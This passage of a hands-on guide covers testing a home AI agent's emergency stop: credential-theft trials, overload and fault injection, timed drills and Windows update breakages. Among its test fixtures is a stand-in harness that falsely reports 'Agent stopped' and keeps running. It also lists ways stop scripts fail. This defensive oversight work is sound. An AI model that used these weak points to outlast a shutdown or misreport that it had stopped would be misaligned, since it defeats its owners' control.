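The recorder and the mailbox matter because whoever holds the stolen credential may be able to edit records on the test machine. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in a 2013 guide to malware that a single email can leave records on the sender's computer, each mail server it passes through and the recipient's computer. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, applies the same idea to agents, treating the log at the receiving end as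 evidence rather than the agent's claims about itself.

A clean result can also mean that the program had nothing left to do. In Zhu and Wang's late-effect tests, the test cancelled the worker program only after the program reported that it had started and had an effect ready, so a rejected effect showed that the fence worked. The owner should likewise see numbers arriving before she stops anything. She should also run one trial without the stop script. That trial should fail, and if it appears to pass, the recorder or her method is faulty.

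After the test with the stand-in program passes, a few trials with the real agent are still necessary, because the agent starts browsers, test suites and other child processes that a ten-line script doesn't.

### What should survive each theft

Each trial gives away one credential, so that the owner can tell which loss caused a failure.

| Stolen credential | What must still work | What she can no longer trust |
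|---|---|---|
| The AI account's password or key | The stop script, the service blocks, the owner's private files | Anything the AI account can edit, including the agent's memory and transcripts |
| The owner's everyday session | The recovery account, the stop script, system-wide service blocks | Her files, browser logins and login items; anything on her screen |
| An administrator's password | External boot media, the unplugged backup, revocation from another device | Every program, log, account and setting on the computer |
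| The cloud account that stores recovery keys | The local login, the printed key, the stop script | The secrecy of the key, and the online copy |
| The credential that operates the stop | The ban on restarting, everyone's files, a second way to stop | That a stop came from the household |

### The AI account's credential

This is the mildest loss, because the agent already has everything its account can reach. The test is whether the account's limits hold. On Windows, they depend on what Microsoft calls security boundaries, which stop one user from reading or changing another's data without permission and one login session from interfering with another. Microsoft generally intends to fix serious flaws in these boundaries through security updates. On Linux and macOS, file ownership and permissions provide much of the same separation.

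On Linux, an administrator can check the most important limits without logging in to the account. If the owner's home folder is `/home/anna`:

```
sudo -u aiagent test -w /srv/agent && echo "check works"
sudo -u aiagent test -w /usr/local/sbin/stop-ai && echo "FAIL: script"
sudo -u aiagent test -w /usr/local/sbin && echo "FAIL: folder"
sudo -u aiagent test -r /home/anna && echo "FAIL: home folder"
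```

Only the first line should print anything. A mistyped path would also print nothing, so she should check the spelling before celebrating.

She can add a canary, here a login that nobody has a reason to use. She saves the password for a second dummy mailbox in a private file in the test owner's home folder. If the provider's records then show a login she didn't make, someone has read a file that the AI account shouldn't be able to open.

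For the trial, her relative logs in to the AI account and stays logged in while she runs the stop script from an administrator account. The open session should end, and a new login should fail with either the password or the key file. The recorder should then show no new activity.

If the account can edit the script, she should correct the ownership and permissions of the script and its folder. If a login still works, the account isn't fully disabled. If the numbers keep coming even though no process is left under the account, they probably come from a container or a service under another account, which she should add to the inventory.

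### The owner's everyday session

Someone at her unlocked laptop, or a harmful program running under her account, can use this session. If her everyday account is a standard one, neither can edit the stop script or unblock a system service. But they can change what she sees, including the process list and password prompts. So instead of typing an administrator's password in this session, she should switch to the recovery account and run the script from there. The trial measures how many seconds the switch adds.

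This case is worse than it looks if the owner's everyday account is an administrator account, as many are. Windows shows a User Account Control prompt before a program gets full rights, but Microsoft classes that prompt as "defense in depth", along with Controlled Folder Access, which protects chosen folders from suspicious apps. By default, Microsoft doesn't issue a security update when someone finds a way around either. Administrator Protection isn't on Microsoft's list of security boundaries, and by default Microsoft doesn't treat unlisted components as boundaries. Until that changes, I would treat the loss of an administrator's everyday session as the loss of an administrator's password. I would do the same on a Mac or Linux computer if the owner types her administrator password in that session.

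The main measurement is the number of working grants. After the stop, she uses her phone to sign the dummy mailbox out of all devices. She then returns to the browser with the stolen session and tries to open a message she hasn't read. If she gets a login page, the test passes. The browser may still show a saved copy of an old message, so she can't use one to judge whether the session still works.

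Stopping the computer's own processes can't substitute for this step. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to connected services. The Mitiga executive similarly complains that the October guidance lists the model, harness, computer and network as layers to monitor, but leaves out the identities and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. His company works in security, so he has a stake in the subject, but the omission matters for a household too.

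If the mailbox still opens, she needs to find the provider's separate option for ending sessions and add it to the inventory. If the stolen session could edit the script or unblock the service, she should change the everyday account to a standard account and run the trial again.

### An administrator's credential

On a running computer, nothing can reliably stop an administrator. Microsoft writes that "Administrators are in control of the security of a device" and can disable its security features or remove its security updates, so it doesn't treat the line between an administrator and the Windows kernel as a security boundary.

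Stolen administrator credentials undermine the checks as well as the controls. The process list, the system log and the stop script all run on software that an administrator can replace. An old Linux security guide, copied on Linuxtopia, warns that altered system commands are often designed to hide harmful activity from a quick inspection, and advises using only trusted programs. An empty process list is therefore weak evidence that the agents have stopped, even after a second run of the stop script.

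The remedy has to start from something no one could have changed with the stolen credential. If she starts the computer from a USB stick made on another machine, the installed system doesn't run, so altered commands on the disk can't affect what she sees. The recovery partition is a weaker choice because it is on the same disk, where an administrator can change it. Disk encryption doesn't help while the computer is on, since BitLocker's stated goal is to protect data when the device is off.

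From the stick, the owner can copy her documents and inspect the disk, but she shouldn't try to repair the installed system piece by piece. CentOS's *Restoring and Recovering Resources* explains that someone who patches a compromised system is left unsure whether it is clean. CISA's *Rebuild Compromised Host CM0027* (2025) instead advises verifying the installation software, wiping the computer, reinstalling and applying updates. It also advises checking backups before using them and being extremely cautious with any made after the compromise.

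For the trial, the relative logs in to the virtual machine as an administrator and adds a harmless service that sends its own series of numbers to the recorder. The owner doesn't know the service's name and isn't supposed to look for it. She shuts the virtual machine down, starts it from an installation image, copies out the test documents, erases the virtual disk, reinstalls the system and restores only the documents. The rebuilt machine should send nothing to the recorder.

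She should record how long it takes to get a working login on the live system on the stick, and how long on the rebuilt computer. The live system may be usable within minutes, while the rebuilt computer may take hours. If the live system is ready soon enough, the household can wait for the rebuild.

If effects continue, she turns the virtual machine off and watches the recorder and mailbox. If the effects then stop, they probably came from something she restored. If they continue, someone is using a grant from elsewhere or a service is finishing queued work, and rebuilding again won't help. She has to revoke the grant or cancel the work at the service.

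### The cloud account that stores recovery keys

A thief with this account can read the recovery key and may also lock the owner out. The key is useless without the disk, but if the laptop is stolen too, its encryption no longer protects it. If the same account also logs her in to Windows or syncs her passwords, the theft exposes those as well, and the trial for her everyday session also applies.

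For this trial, the owner needs a spare disk or a virtual machine with a simulated TPM, and a dummy cloud account that holds the disk's recovery key. The relative changes the account's password. Without using the cloud account, the owner then opens the recovery environment, unlocks the disk with the printed key, restarts normally, logs in to the recovery account and runs the stop script. Afterwards she replaces the recovery key and checks that the new key unlocks the disk and the old one fails.

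She should also check whether the computer has saved the new key to the account the relative controls. If it has, replacing the key achieved nothing, and she has to regain the account or disconnect it from the computer before making another key.

If she can't unlock the disk without the cloud account, she may have no way to repair it. She loses an afternoon if this happens on the test disk. For her own computer, she should print the key straight away and add a local recovery account if she has none.

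### The credential that operates the stop

A family member's login may have permission only to run the stop script. Someone who steals it can stop the agent repeatedly, which is only a nuisance unless people depend on something the agent does. They might also change the password so that the family member can't use the login in an emergency, but this matters only if the household has no other way to stop the agent.

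The credential is safe to hand out only if it allows nothing more than a stop. As Surapani and colleagues point out for agents, a valid credential doesn't settle what its holder may do. On Linux, for a relative whose account is `sam`, this rule in a file created with `sudo visudo -f /etc/sudoers.d/stop-ai` sets the limit:

```
sam ALL=(root) NOPASSWD: /usr/local/sbin/stop-ai ""
```

The empty quotation marks prevent `sam` from passing the script any options. `sudo -l -U sam` should list only this command. During the trial, `sam` should be able to stop the agent but not restart it, edit the script or open the owner's files. The owner then disables `sam` and uses the recovery account to stop the agent, to confirm that the household can still do so after losing this credential.

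The rule can't verify that a stop came from the household. Khan's SoundGate can't either, and leaves that to whoever installs it. On Linux, `sudo journalctl _COMM=sudo --since today` usually shows which account ran the script and when, but not who was at the keyboard. If `sam` can do more than stop the agent, the owner should narrow the rule. If `sam` was the only way to stop the agent, she should add a second way before relying on either.

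### False stops and unauthorised restarts

A script that kills every program on the computer would pass most of these trials, so the owner also needs trials in which nothing is wrong. In these, the agent works on a harmless job while an unsaved document is open in her own account and another family member is logged in. After the stop, the document and the other session should be untouched. Running the script a second time should change nothing.

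She should then restart the agent properly and time how long it takes to finish the job without repeating or losing any of it. This time is the cost of a false stop in the earlier calculation of when to stop an agent. With a cost of 20 minutes, stopping made sense above a 1.6% chance of harm. If recovery really takes 45 minutes, and a missed stop still costs 20 hours, the threshold is

$$\frac{45}{45 + 1200} \approx 3.6\%$$

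It is still low, but a household that loses 45 minutes to every false alarm may start to hesitate before shutting the agents off, so making the restart easier for the owner would be worth the effort.

For unauthorised restarts, she leaves the agent stopped and tries the ordinary ways of starting it:

- the normal start command or icon, from the AI account, her everyday account and the family member's account
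- a reboot, followed by a login to each account
- a scheduled job set for ten minutes later, before the stop
- an update to the agent's software, run from an administrator account

None of these should start the agent. If the update does, for example by replacing the service file, she should run the stop script after every update until she has approved a restart. The last trial is a restart that she has approved, using the administrator's password. It should succeed. If it doesn't, the earlier attempts may have failed only because the installation was broken.

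### How many clean trials mean something

If a stop fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

To support the claim that the failure rate is below 5%, she needs enough trials that a system failing 5% of the time would rarely pass them all. "Rarely" usually means no more than 5% of the time, which corresponds to 95% confidence:

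$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

She therefore needs 59 trials without a failure, as in the earlier example of a restored agent's jobs. To show a failure rate below 1%, she would need 299, the number Process Excellence Network gives for testing manufactured goods.

| Trials with no failures | Failure rate they rule out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% or more |
| 30 | 10% or more |
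| 59 | 5% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |

For a quick estimate, Quality Digest (2017) recommends dividing 3 by the number of clean trials. The rule works well for about 30 or more trials but is too pessimistic for fewer.

One failure means the system hasn't passed. After a repair, the owner repeats the trial that failed, then starts the count again, because the earlier results came from the unrepaired system. Even a stop that fails only 1% of the time has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 trials.

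She should count each trial as a pass or a failure rather than average the stopping times. Minitab's *How Many Samples Do You Need to Be Confident* explains that pass-or-fail sampling works for any distribution of measurements, while the method based on measured values needs fewer samples but assumes a normal distribution. Stopping times are unlikely to be normally distributed, because most may be around a second, with an occasional 90 seconds when systemd waits for a program that doesn't exit.

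Keeping the trials independent takes some care. Suppose a fault occurs only if the stop falls within a particular three seconds of each minute. If the owner always stops the agent 20 seconds after it starts, all 59 trials test the same moment and she may never see the fault. If she picks the moment at random, each trial has a 5% chance of hitting the fault, and 59 trials have about a 95% chance of finding it. Starting every trial from the same snapshot prevents changes made in one trial from affecting the next. The real agent's behavior also varies between trials.

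Only checks for faults that depend on timing need repeating. If file permissions prevent the AI account from editing the script, they will do so every time, so one check after each change to the system is enough. Four-minute trials can run unattended, and 59 of them take about four hours, while 299 take about 20 hours. The 90-minute watch and the full rebuild are too slow to repeat that often. A handful of each is realistic, but supports a weaker claim.

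Even 299 trials without a failure using the AI account's credential don't show whether the shutdown would withstand a stolen administrator's password, which could defeat it every time. Adding up trials from all five cases doesn't help, because the combined failure rate would apply only if real thefts occurred in the same proportions as her tests. The calculation also assumes that faults occur at random, but an intruder can look for the one weak moment and wait for it. The October guidance tells organisations to expect that agents will often find gaps too. Finding and closing a gap is therefore more useful against either than measuring a low failure rate.

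### A filled-in record

This invented record covers one trial in which the everyday session is lost. The relative filled it in using the recorder and a phone, because Lu advises keeping the checks and records out of reach of the software under test.

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Date and system | December 14, 2026; Linux virtual machine, snapshot 3; stop script of December 10 |
| Credential given away | The owner's everyday session (standard account) |
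| Limits set beforehand | Last effect within 10 seconds; no late effects in 90 minutes; no processes; no working grants; login within 5 minutes |
| Effects arriving before the stop | Yes, numbers 1 to 212 |
| Command given | 2:00:00 PM, from the recovery account |
| "Stopped" displayed | 2:00:03 PM |
| Last effect | 2:00:02 PM, so 2 seconds: pass |
| Late effects by 3:30 PM | None at the recorder, test folder or mailbox: pass |
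| Processes after the stop / after a reboot | 0 / 0: pass |
| Mail token | Rejected with error 401 at 3:10 PM: pass |
| Browser session | Login page at 2:12 PM: pass |
| Calendar token | Timed out at 2:20 PM and 3:25 PM: **cannot be determined** |
| Working login | 1 minute 50 seconds: pass |
| Overall | **Not a pass** |
| Next step | Try the calendar token again when the service responds; remove its connection; ask the provider about pending jobs |

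The calendar service didn't respond, perhaps because it was down, so it never rejected the token, which may work again as soon as the service recovers. The 90 quiet minutes don't show whether the token still works, because the stand-in program never used the calendar. Calling this a pass would treat a missing response as a success, which Zhu and Wang's system never does with a timeout.

The owner also shouldn't drop trials with missing evidence from her count, because the fault she is looking for sometimes causes the loss. For example, an agent that wouldn't stop might also flood the network and cut off the recorder. If three of 59 trials end this way and the other 56 are clean, it is safer to count the three as failures. She can then rule out only failure rates above about 13%, instead of those above 5%.

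## Testing under overload and with the AI missing or corrupt

The theft trials run on a computer with spare memory and disk space. In a real emergency, the agent the owner wants to stop may have used up both.

### What the stop script needs

Most commands in a script are separate programs. Each one needs a free process slot, some memory and often a read from the disk. Suppose a script has 12 commands that take 0.02 seconds each on an idle computer, about a quarter of a second in all. If the computer is swapping so heavily that each command takes 4 seconds, the script takes

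$$12 \times 4\ \text{s} = 48\ \text{s}$$

and an agent that deletes 300 files a minute removes another 240 in that time.

A shortage can also end the script partway. If no process slot is free, bash, the usual Linux shell, retries for about 15 seconds and then normally abandons the script. If the disk is full, a script that starts by writing to a log and exits on any error will stop before it kills anything. A script that revokes a token online before killing anything may stall if the network is down.

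Under overload, it is therefore better to kill first, using only commands built into the shell. The kill frees memory and process slots for the commands that follow:

```
#!/bin/bash
G=/sys/fs/cgroup/system.slice/ai-harness.service
echo 1 > $G/cgroup.kill
/usr/bin/mv -n /etc/systemd/system/ai-harness.service /root/
/usr/bin/systemctl mask ai-harness.service
echo 1 > $G/cgroup.kill
```

Normally the owner blocks restarts before killing the agent. This script kills first, so systemd may start a replacement before the mask takes effect, and the last line kills that replacement. If there was no replacement, that line prints a harmless error. The `-n` prevents a second run from overwriting the saved service file. If the computer can't start the script, typing `. /usr/local/sbin/stop-ai` in a root shell that is already open runs it without starting a new process for the script.

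### A disposable machine with a hard time limit

The tests reuse the virtual machine and the stand-in program from the theft trials. In this example, the virtual machine has 4 GB of memory, 1 GB of swap and a 25 GB disk. The real computer needs that much memory and disk space free, because a virtual disk that grows on demand can fill the real one.

*stress-ng*, a free Linux program, can overload each part of a computer separately. It needs some care. Unless the owner sets a limit, it runs for 24 hours, and it can overrun a limit if the system has swapped it out. When run as root, it also protects its own processes from the out-of-memory killer. She should therefore run it under the AI account and set a second limit outside the virtual machine. With VirtualBox, a free program that runs virtual machines, she types this on the real computer before each test:

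```
sleep 600; VBoxManage controlvm agent-test poweroff
```

After ten minutes, this cuts the virtual machine's power, whatever is happening inside.

A load program is a better starting point than the real agent because it can repeat nearly the same load. When Zheng and colleagues gave an agent the same task three times, it took 222, 259 and 402 seconds and produced a different solution each time. A few runs with the real agent are still worth doing at the end.

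### One test for each resource

To create a load, the owner adds the first of these lines and one of the others to the stand-in program, just before its loop:

```
L="/usr/bin/stress-ng --temp-path /srv/agent/test --no-oom-adjust -t 120"
$L --vm 6 --vm-bytes 6G --vm-keep &       # memory
$L --vforkmany 4 &                        # process slots
$L --cpu 64 &                             # processor
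cat /dev/zero > /srv/agent/test/fill &    # disk
```

The load then belongs to the agent's control group, so the agent's limits apply to it and the stop script should end it. Before the memory test, she needs to add `OOMPolicy=continue` to the service file. Otherwise systemd normally stops the whole service when the kernel kills one of its processes, and the test ends before she has done anything. Before the process-slot test, she needs to shrink the system's process table with `sudo sysctl kernel.pid_max=2000`, because Linux normally limits a single account to far fewer processes than a table of the usual size can hold.

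Every test has the same pass conditions as the theft trials, plus one of its own:

| Resource | How she triggers the stop | Additional pass condition | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Text console | Her own programs are still running | The login times out, or the kernel kills her browser |
| Process slots | A root shell opened beforehand | New commands start right after the kill | The script ends with a "fork" error |
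| Processor | A terminal on the desktop | The script finishes all its steps | A time limit inside the script expires |
| Disk | Text console | The script finishes while the disk is still full | The script can't write its log and exits |
| Graphics memory | A second device | The picture returns, and no AI process holds graphics memory | The harness is dead, but the model server still holds the memory |

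A load can also keep the stand-in program from working, since `touch` and `curl` each need a process slot. If the numbers stop arriving before she runs the stop script, she has to judge whether the stop worked by checking which processes are still running, and she can't use the trial as evidence about late effects.

Running the `cat` line as root makes the disk test harder because it also fills the space that the ext4 file system reserves for root. Otherwise, the script may still be able to write its log in that space after the agent has filled the rest. A system log full of the agent's errors could also use up the reserve.

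To fill the graphics memory, she uses the test system on the spare disk and loads the household's usual local model, then a second one, until `nvidia-smi` shows the card nearly full. *stress-ng* has a graphics load too, but its standard image takes only about 64 MB at four bytes per pixel, so filling an 8 GB card would need more than a hundred copies. She should save her work on other computers first and be ready to hold down the power button, since `VBoxManage` can't switch off a physical machine.

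On Windows, Testlimit, a small tool that Russinovich (2016) published through Microsoft, creates similar shortages:

```
testlimit64 -d 100 -e 1 -c 80
```

This takes another 100 MB every second until it holds 8 GB, and keeps that memory until someone ends the program. Replacing `-d 100` with `-p` makes it create processes instead. Testlimit has no time limit, so the outer time limit is essential. An answer in Microsoft's *How to simulate an Out-Of-Memory (OOM) condition in a Win32 desktop application* warns that using up the Windows kernel's own memory can crash the system, and recommends a virtual machine. To confirm the shortage, she can look in Event Viewer's System log for event 2004, which Microsoft says indicates that the system is low on virtual memory.

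### Two shortages at once

A script can pass the memory test and the disk test but still fail when both run out together. Many Linux systems keep `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files, in memory. A script that writes a file there passes the disk test because memory is free. It passes the memory test because the system can swap other data to the disk, but it fails when neither has room. Windows and macOS have a similar weakness, because both can enlarge their swap space when memory runs short, but only if the disk has room.

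On Linux, the owner adds the memory and disk lines together. On Windows, she fills the virtual disk with copies of a large file before starting Testlimit.

Of the ten possible pairs of the five resources, memory with disk is worth testing for the reasons above. Memory with process slots is also worth testing because a program that keeps starting copies of itself uses up both. The other eight pairs can wait unless her agent has used up both resources in one of them before.

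### Stopping it from a second device

The second device may be a phone, or the real computer connecting to the virtual machine. If the recovery account is called `recovery`:

```
ssh -t recovery@192.168.56.10 sudo /usr/local/sbin/stop-ai
```

She tries this once with a new connection and once in a session she opened before the load began. The new connection has to start several processes and read login files from a busy disk, so it may fail while the open session still works. If the new connection fails, the household should open a session at the first sign of trouble, before the screen freezes.

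The test should also cover a home network without internet access. If the login works only while the router is connected to the internet, it probably depends on a name lookup or an online account.

### Ten runs with limits and ten without

Suppose the system and desktop use 2 GB of the virtual machine's 4 GB, and the load grows by 250 MB a second. Without limits, free memory and swap together last

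$$\frac{2\ \text{GB} + 1\ \text{GB}}{0.25\ \text{GB/s}} = 12\ \text{s}$$

With `MemoryMax=1G` and `MemorySwapMax=0`, the load stops growing after 4 seconds and leaves 1 GB of memory and all the swap free. The owner triggers the stop at a random moment between 20 and 60 seconds into each run. These invented results show what she might record:

| | Idle, 10 runs | Load without limits, 10 runs | Load with limits, 10 runs |
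|---|---|---|---|
| Last effect within 10 seconds | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Slowest stop | 1 s | 74 s | 2 s |
| Runs with late effects | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Login within 5 minutes | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The script would have seemed sound from the idle runs alone, but the runs without limits show that it isn't. The limits only hide the weakness. She should keep the limits, rewrite the script to kill first, and repeat the runs without limits, because an update or a mistyped setting could remove them one day. She should also look into the two late-effect runs, which suggest that the script prints "stopped" without checking. Even with limits, ten clean runs are too few to show that failures are rare.

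Some evidence suggests that controlling an agent's memory use helps other work on the same machine. In a preliminary test, Zheng and colleagues' controller cut the slowest response times of high-priority work by 29% when memory was short. They measured other agents' work, not a person's login, so the figure doesn't predict how quickly an owner could log in.

### Breaking the AI stack on purpose

The next tests remove or damage one part of the AI stack at a time. After each fault, the owner checks that she can still log in, open and save a file, change a network setting, run the stop script, and start the computer from its rescue environment. She also runs these checks once before breaking anything, so that she doesn't blame the AI for an unrelated problem.

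| Fault | How to create it in the virtual machine | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Disconnect the virtual network cable | The script waits for a website before it kills anything |
| Provider unreachable | Redirect its address in `/etc/hosts` | New terminal windows wait for a model |
| Model file truncated | `truncate -s 1G` and the file's path | The model server crashes and restarts repeatedly, filling the log |
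| Harness deleted | Delete its program folder while it is running | The script calls the agent's own stop command, which no longer exists |
| Settings unreadable | Replace the settings file with random data | The script looks up the service's name there and finds nothing |
| AI account removed | `sudo userdel -f aiagent` | `pkill -U aiagent` rejects the name and kills nothing |

She should test two ways a provider can be unreachable, because a login or terminal that handles an immediate failure may still hang when it gets no reply. If she redirects the provider's address to 127.0.0.1, connections normally fail at once. If she redirects it to 192.0.2.1, an address reserved for examples, nothing answers and programs wait, sometimes for minutes.

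Deleting the harness on Linux doesn't stop it, because a running process keeps access to its deleted program file. The agent may keep running while every command that includes its name fails. Removing the account similarly leaves its processes running under its numeric user ID, so the script should use `pkill -KILL -U 1001`, which works whether or not the account name still exists.

When testing with a truncated model file, the owner should also watch the recorder for connections to a cloud provider. A harness that falls back to another model has not failed safely, particularly if she chose a local model to keep her files private.

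The virtual machine can also imitate a corrupt harness that reports a stop and keeps working. She adds this line near the top of the stand-in program:

```
trap 'echo "Agent stopped."' TERM
```

When asked to exit, the program now prints that message and keeps running. The stop script should force it to quit within the usual 10 seconds. If the script takes 90 seconds, it is probably waiting for systemd's timeout on the exit request.

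None of these faults should affect the rescue environment, but it may still be unusable if the recovery key is in a note that only the agent can find. The owner should therefore use only the printed copy in these tests.

### The timed drill

The full drill runs from a cold start to a usable desktop with no AI component running. It uses the spare-disk system on the real computer, with the agent set to start at boot. Someone who didn't write the instructions follows them from a paper copy, while the person who wrote them times the drill without speaking.

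| Step on the sheet | Finished when | Suggested limit, from pressing the power button |
|---|---|---|
| Unplug the network cable and the router, then turn the computer on | The first prompt appears | 1 minute |
| Unlock the disk and log in to the recovery account | The desktop responds | 4 minutes |
| Run the stop script | It lists no remaining processes | 5 minutes |
| Restart and log in again | The desktop responds | 9 minutes |
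| Compare the processes, services and schedules with the inventory | None of the AI entries is running or enabled | 13 minutes |
| Open and save a document, reconnect the network and load a web page | Both work | 16 minutes |

Unplugging the router is more reliable than switching off Wi-Fi in Windows. According to Mynavi News' *Windows 11、11月更新プログラムで何が変わる？* (2026), the Windows recovery environment is gaining the ability to reconnect to saved Wi-Fi networks automatically, so a computer that fails to start could go online.

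If the reader asks a question or hesitates for more than half a minute, the sheet needs correcting at that point. The fault may be as small as a misleading character in a command. Word processors often turn two hyphens into one long dash, and in many fonts the letter l looks like the number 1, so a reader who copies a command exactly may still type the wrong thing. Each step also needs a line about what to do if it fails, such as "If the login takes longer than five minutes, hold down the power button and go to the page about the USB stick."

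After a correction, the next drill needs a new reader, because the first one has learned the answers. A small household will soon run out of new readers, but a neighbour can do the drill, since the spare disk holds nothing private. Once a reader has completed the basic drill, whoever wrote the sheet can secretly introduce one of the faults above before the next one and see whether the sheet still works.

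### WMIC and the script that printed "stopped"

An update can break a stop script that nobody has edited. Many agents on Windows run as `node.exe`, and an owner might have copied this batch file from an old forum post to pick out the right one:

```
wmic process where "name='node.exe' and CommandLine like '%%openclaw%%'" call terminate
echo Agent stopped.
```

Microsoft has removed WMIC, a command for managing Windows. On a computer without it, the first line of the batch file produces an error, but the file keeps running and the second line prints a message that the agent has stopped.

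Microsoft gave plenty of warning before removing WMIC. According to its *Windows Management Instrumentation Command-line (WMIC) removal from Windows* (2025), Microsoft declared the tool outdated in Windows 10 in 2021, turned it off by default in 2024, and in 2025 began removing it from PCs that upgraded to version 25H2, though users could add it back. In 2026 it withdrew that option. Mynavi News lists the removal among the changes in 26H2, but staying on 24H2 or 25H2 doesn't avoid it. Those versions also lose the command, with the August preview update or, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft is killing WMIC after years of warnings*, the September security update. On an up-to-date 25H2 computer, 26H2 installs much like a monthly update, so an owner could easily treat it as routine.

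The system underneath WMIC is still part of Windows, and PowerShell can do the same job from an administrator's window:

```
$f = "Name='node.exe' AND CommandLine LIKE '%openclaw%'"
Get-CimInstance Win32_Process -Filter $f | Invoke-CimMethod -MethodName Terminate
```

Microsoft also offers WMIC as a temporary download, but warns that it isn't a secure long-term solution. Writing two new lines for a stop script is less trouble than continuing to rely on an abandoned tool.

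### Stricter signature checks, and other surprises

A digital signature lets Windows check that a script hasn't changed since its author signed it, and an owner can set PowerShell to run only signed scripts. On November 10, 2026, Windows became stricter about how a signed script stores its text, as Microsoft's *Encoding Guidance for Signed PowerShell Scripts* (2026) explains.

The problem lies in how a file represents letters as numbers, which today is usually done with UTF-8. If a script contained sequences that aren't valid UTF-8, Windows sometimes substituted other characters and accepted the signature anyway, but now it rejects the file. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoftの11月更新でPowerShellスクリプトが動かなくなる可能性、対処法を公開* (2026), the change can also affect scripts saved in Shift-JIS, an older method for Japanese text, and UTF-8 files without a byte order mark, which identifies the method at the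 start of a file. A comment in Japanese could therefore be enough to make Windows reject a stop script that worked in October.

This command shows the result of the check:

```
Get-AuthenticodeSignature "C:\Program Files\StopAI\stop-ai.ps1"
```

The status should be `Valid`. If it is now `NotSigned`, she should read the script to make sure it is still hers, save it in Notepad as "UTF-8 with BOM", and sign it again. Microsoft also provides a repair tool that can scan for affected files. A script written only in unaccented English letters should avoid the problem. Someone who has never signed a script or required signatures probably won't notice the change.

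Other updates have affected different parts of a shutdown:

- Since December 2025, Windows PowerShell 5.1 has asked for confirmation when a script uses `Invoke-WebRequest` to fetch a web page in the ordinary way. Microsoft (2025) says home users generally don't need to do anything, but also that an unattended script can hang at the prompt. A home stop script that contacts a website is one of the exceptions. Adding `-UseBasicParsing` prevents the prompt.
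- A January 2026 update made some PCs restart when their users tried to shut them down, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft confirms KB5073455 update is causing Windows 11 shutdown problems*. It affected only Enterprise and IoT editions of version 23H2. On such a computer, someone who chose "Shut down" to stop an agent and walked away could have started it again.
- After a preview update in October 2026, some Remote Desktop connections failed because of a certificate mismatch. @IT reports that the November update fixed this. Until then, an owner who relied on Remote Desktop for her second device might have been unable to connect.
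- Anyone who updates Windows installation media by hand now has to include a file called `boot.stl`, Mynavi News reports, or the media may not start.

### When to repeat the tests

| After | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A monthly system update | The stop script on an idle test system; its signature, if it has one; a login from the second device |
| A new version of the operating system, a new kernel or a new graphics driver | All the load and fault tests; the USB stick |
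| An update to the harness or model server | The stop script, the memory test and the deleted-harness test |
| New memory, a new disk or a new graphics card | The load tests, with recalculated limits |
| Any change to the stop script | All the load and fault tests |
| Six months, or a change in who lives in the house | The drill, with a new reader |

The monthly test takes perhaps ten minutes. The virtual machine can give some early warning of changes that break a script, because Microsoft offers many changes as an optional preview before the main update. An owner who installed the August 2026 preview only in her virtual machine would have learned that her WMIC script no longer worked, and could have rewritten it before September's update reached her own computer. Security changes may arrive without a preview. According to @IT, there is no preview in December 2026, and the normal schedule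 resumes in January.

After each update, she has to save a new snapshot of the virtual machine. If she keeps restoring the one she made in October, every later test will run on the version of Windows from October.
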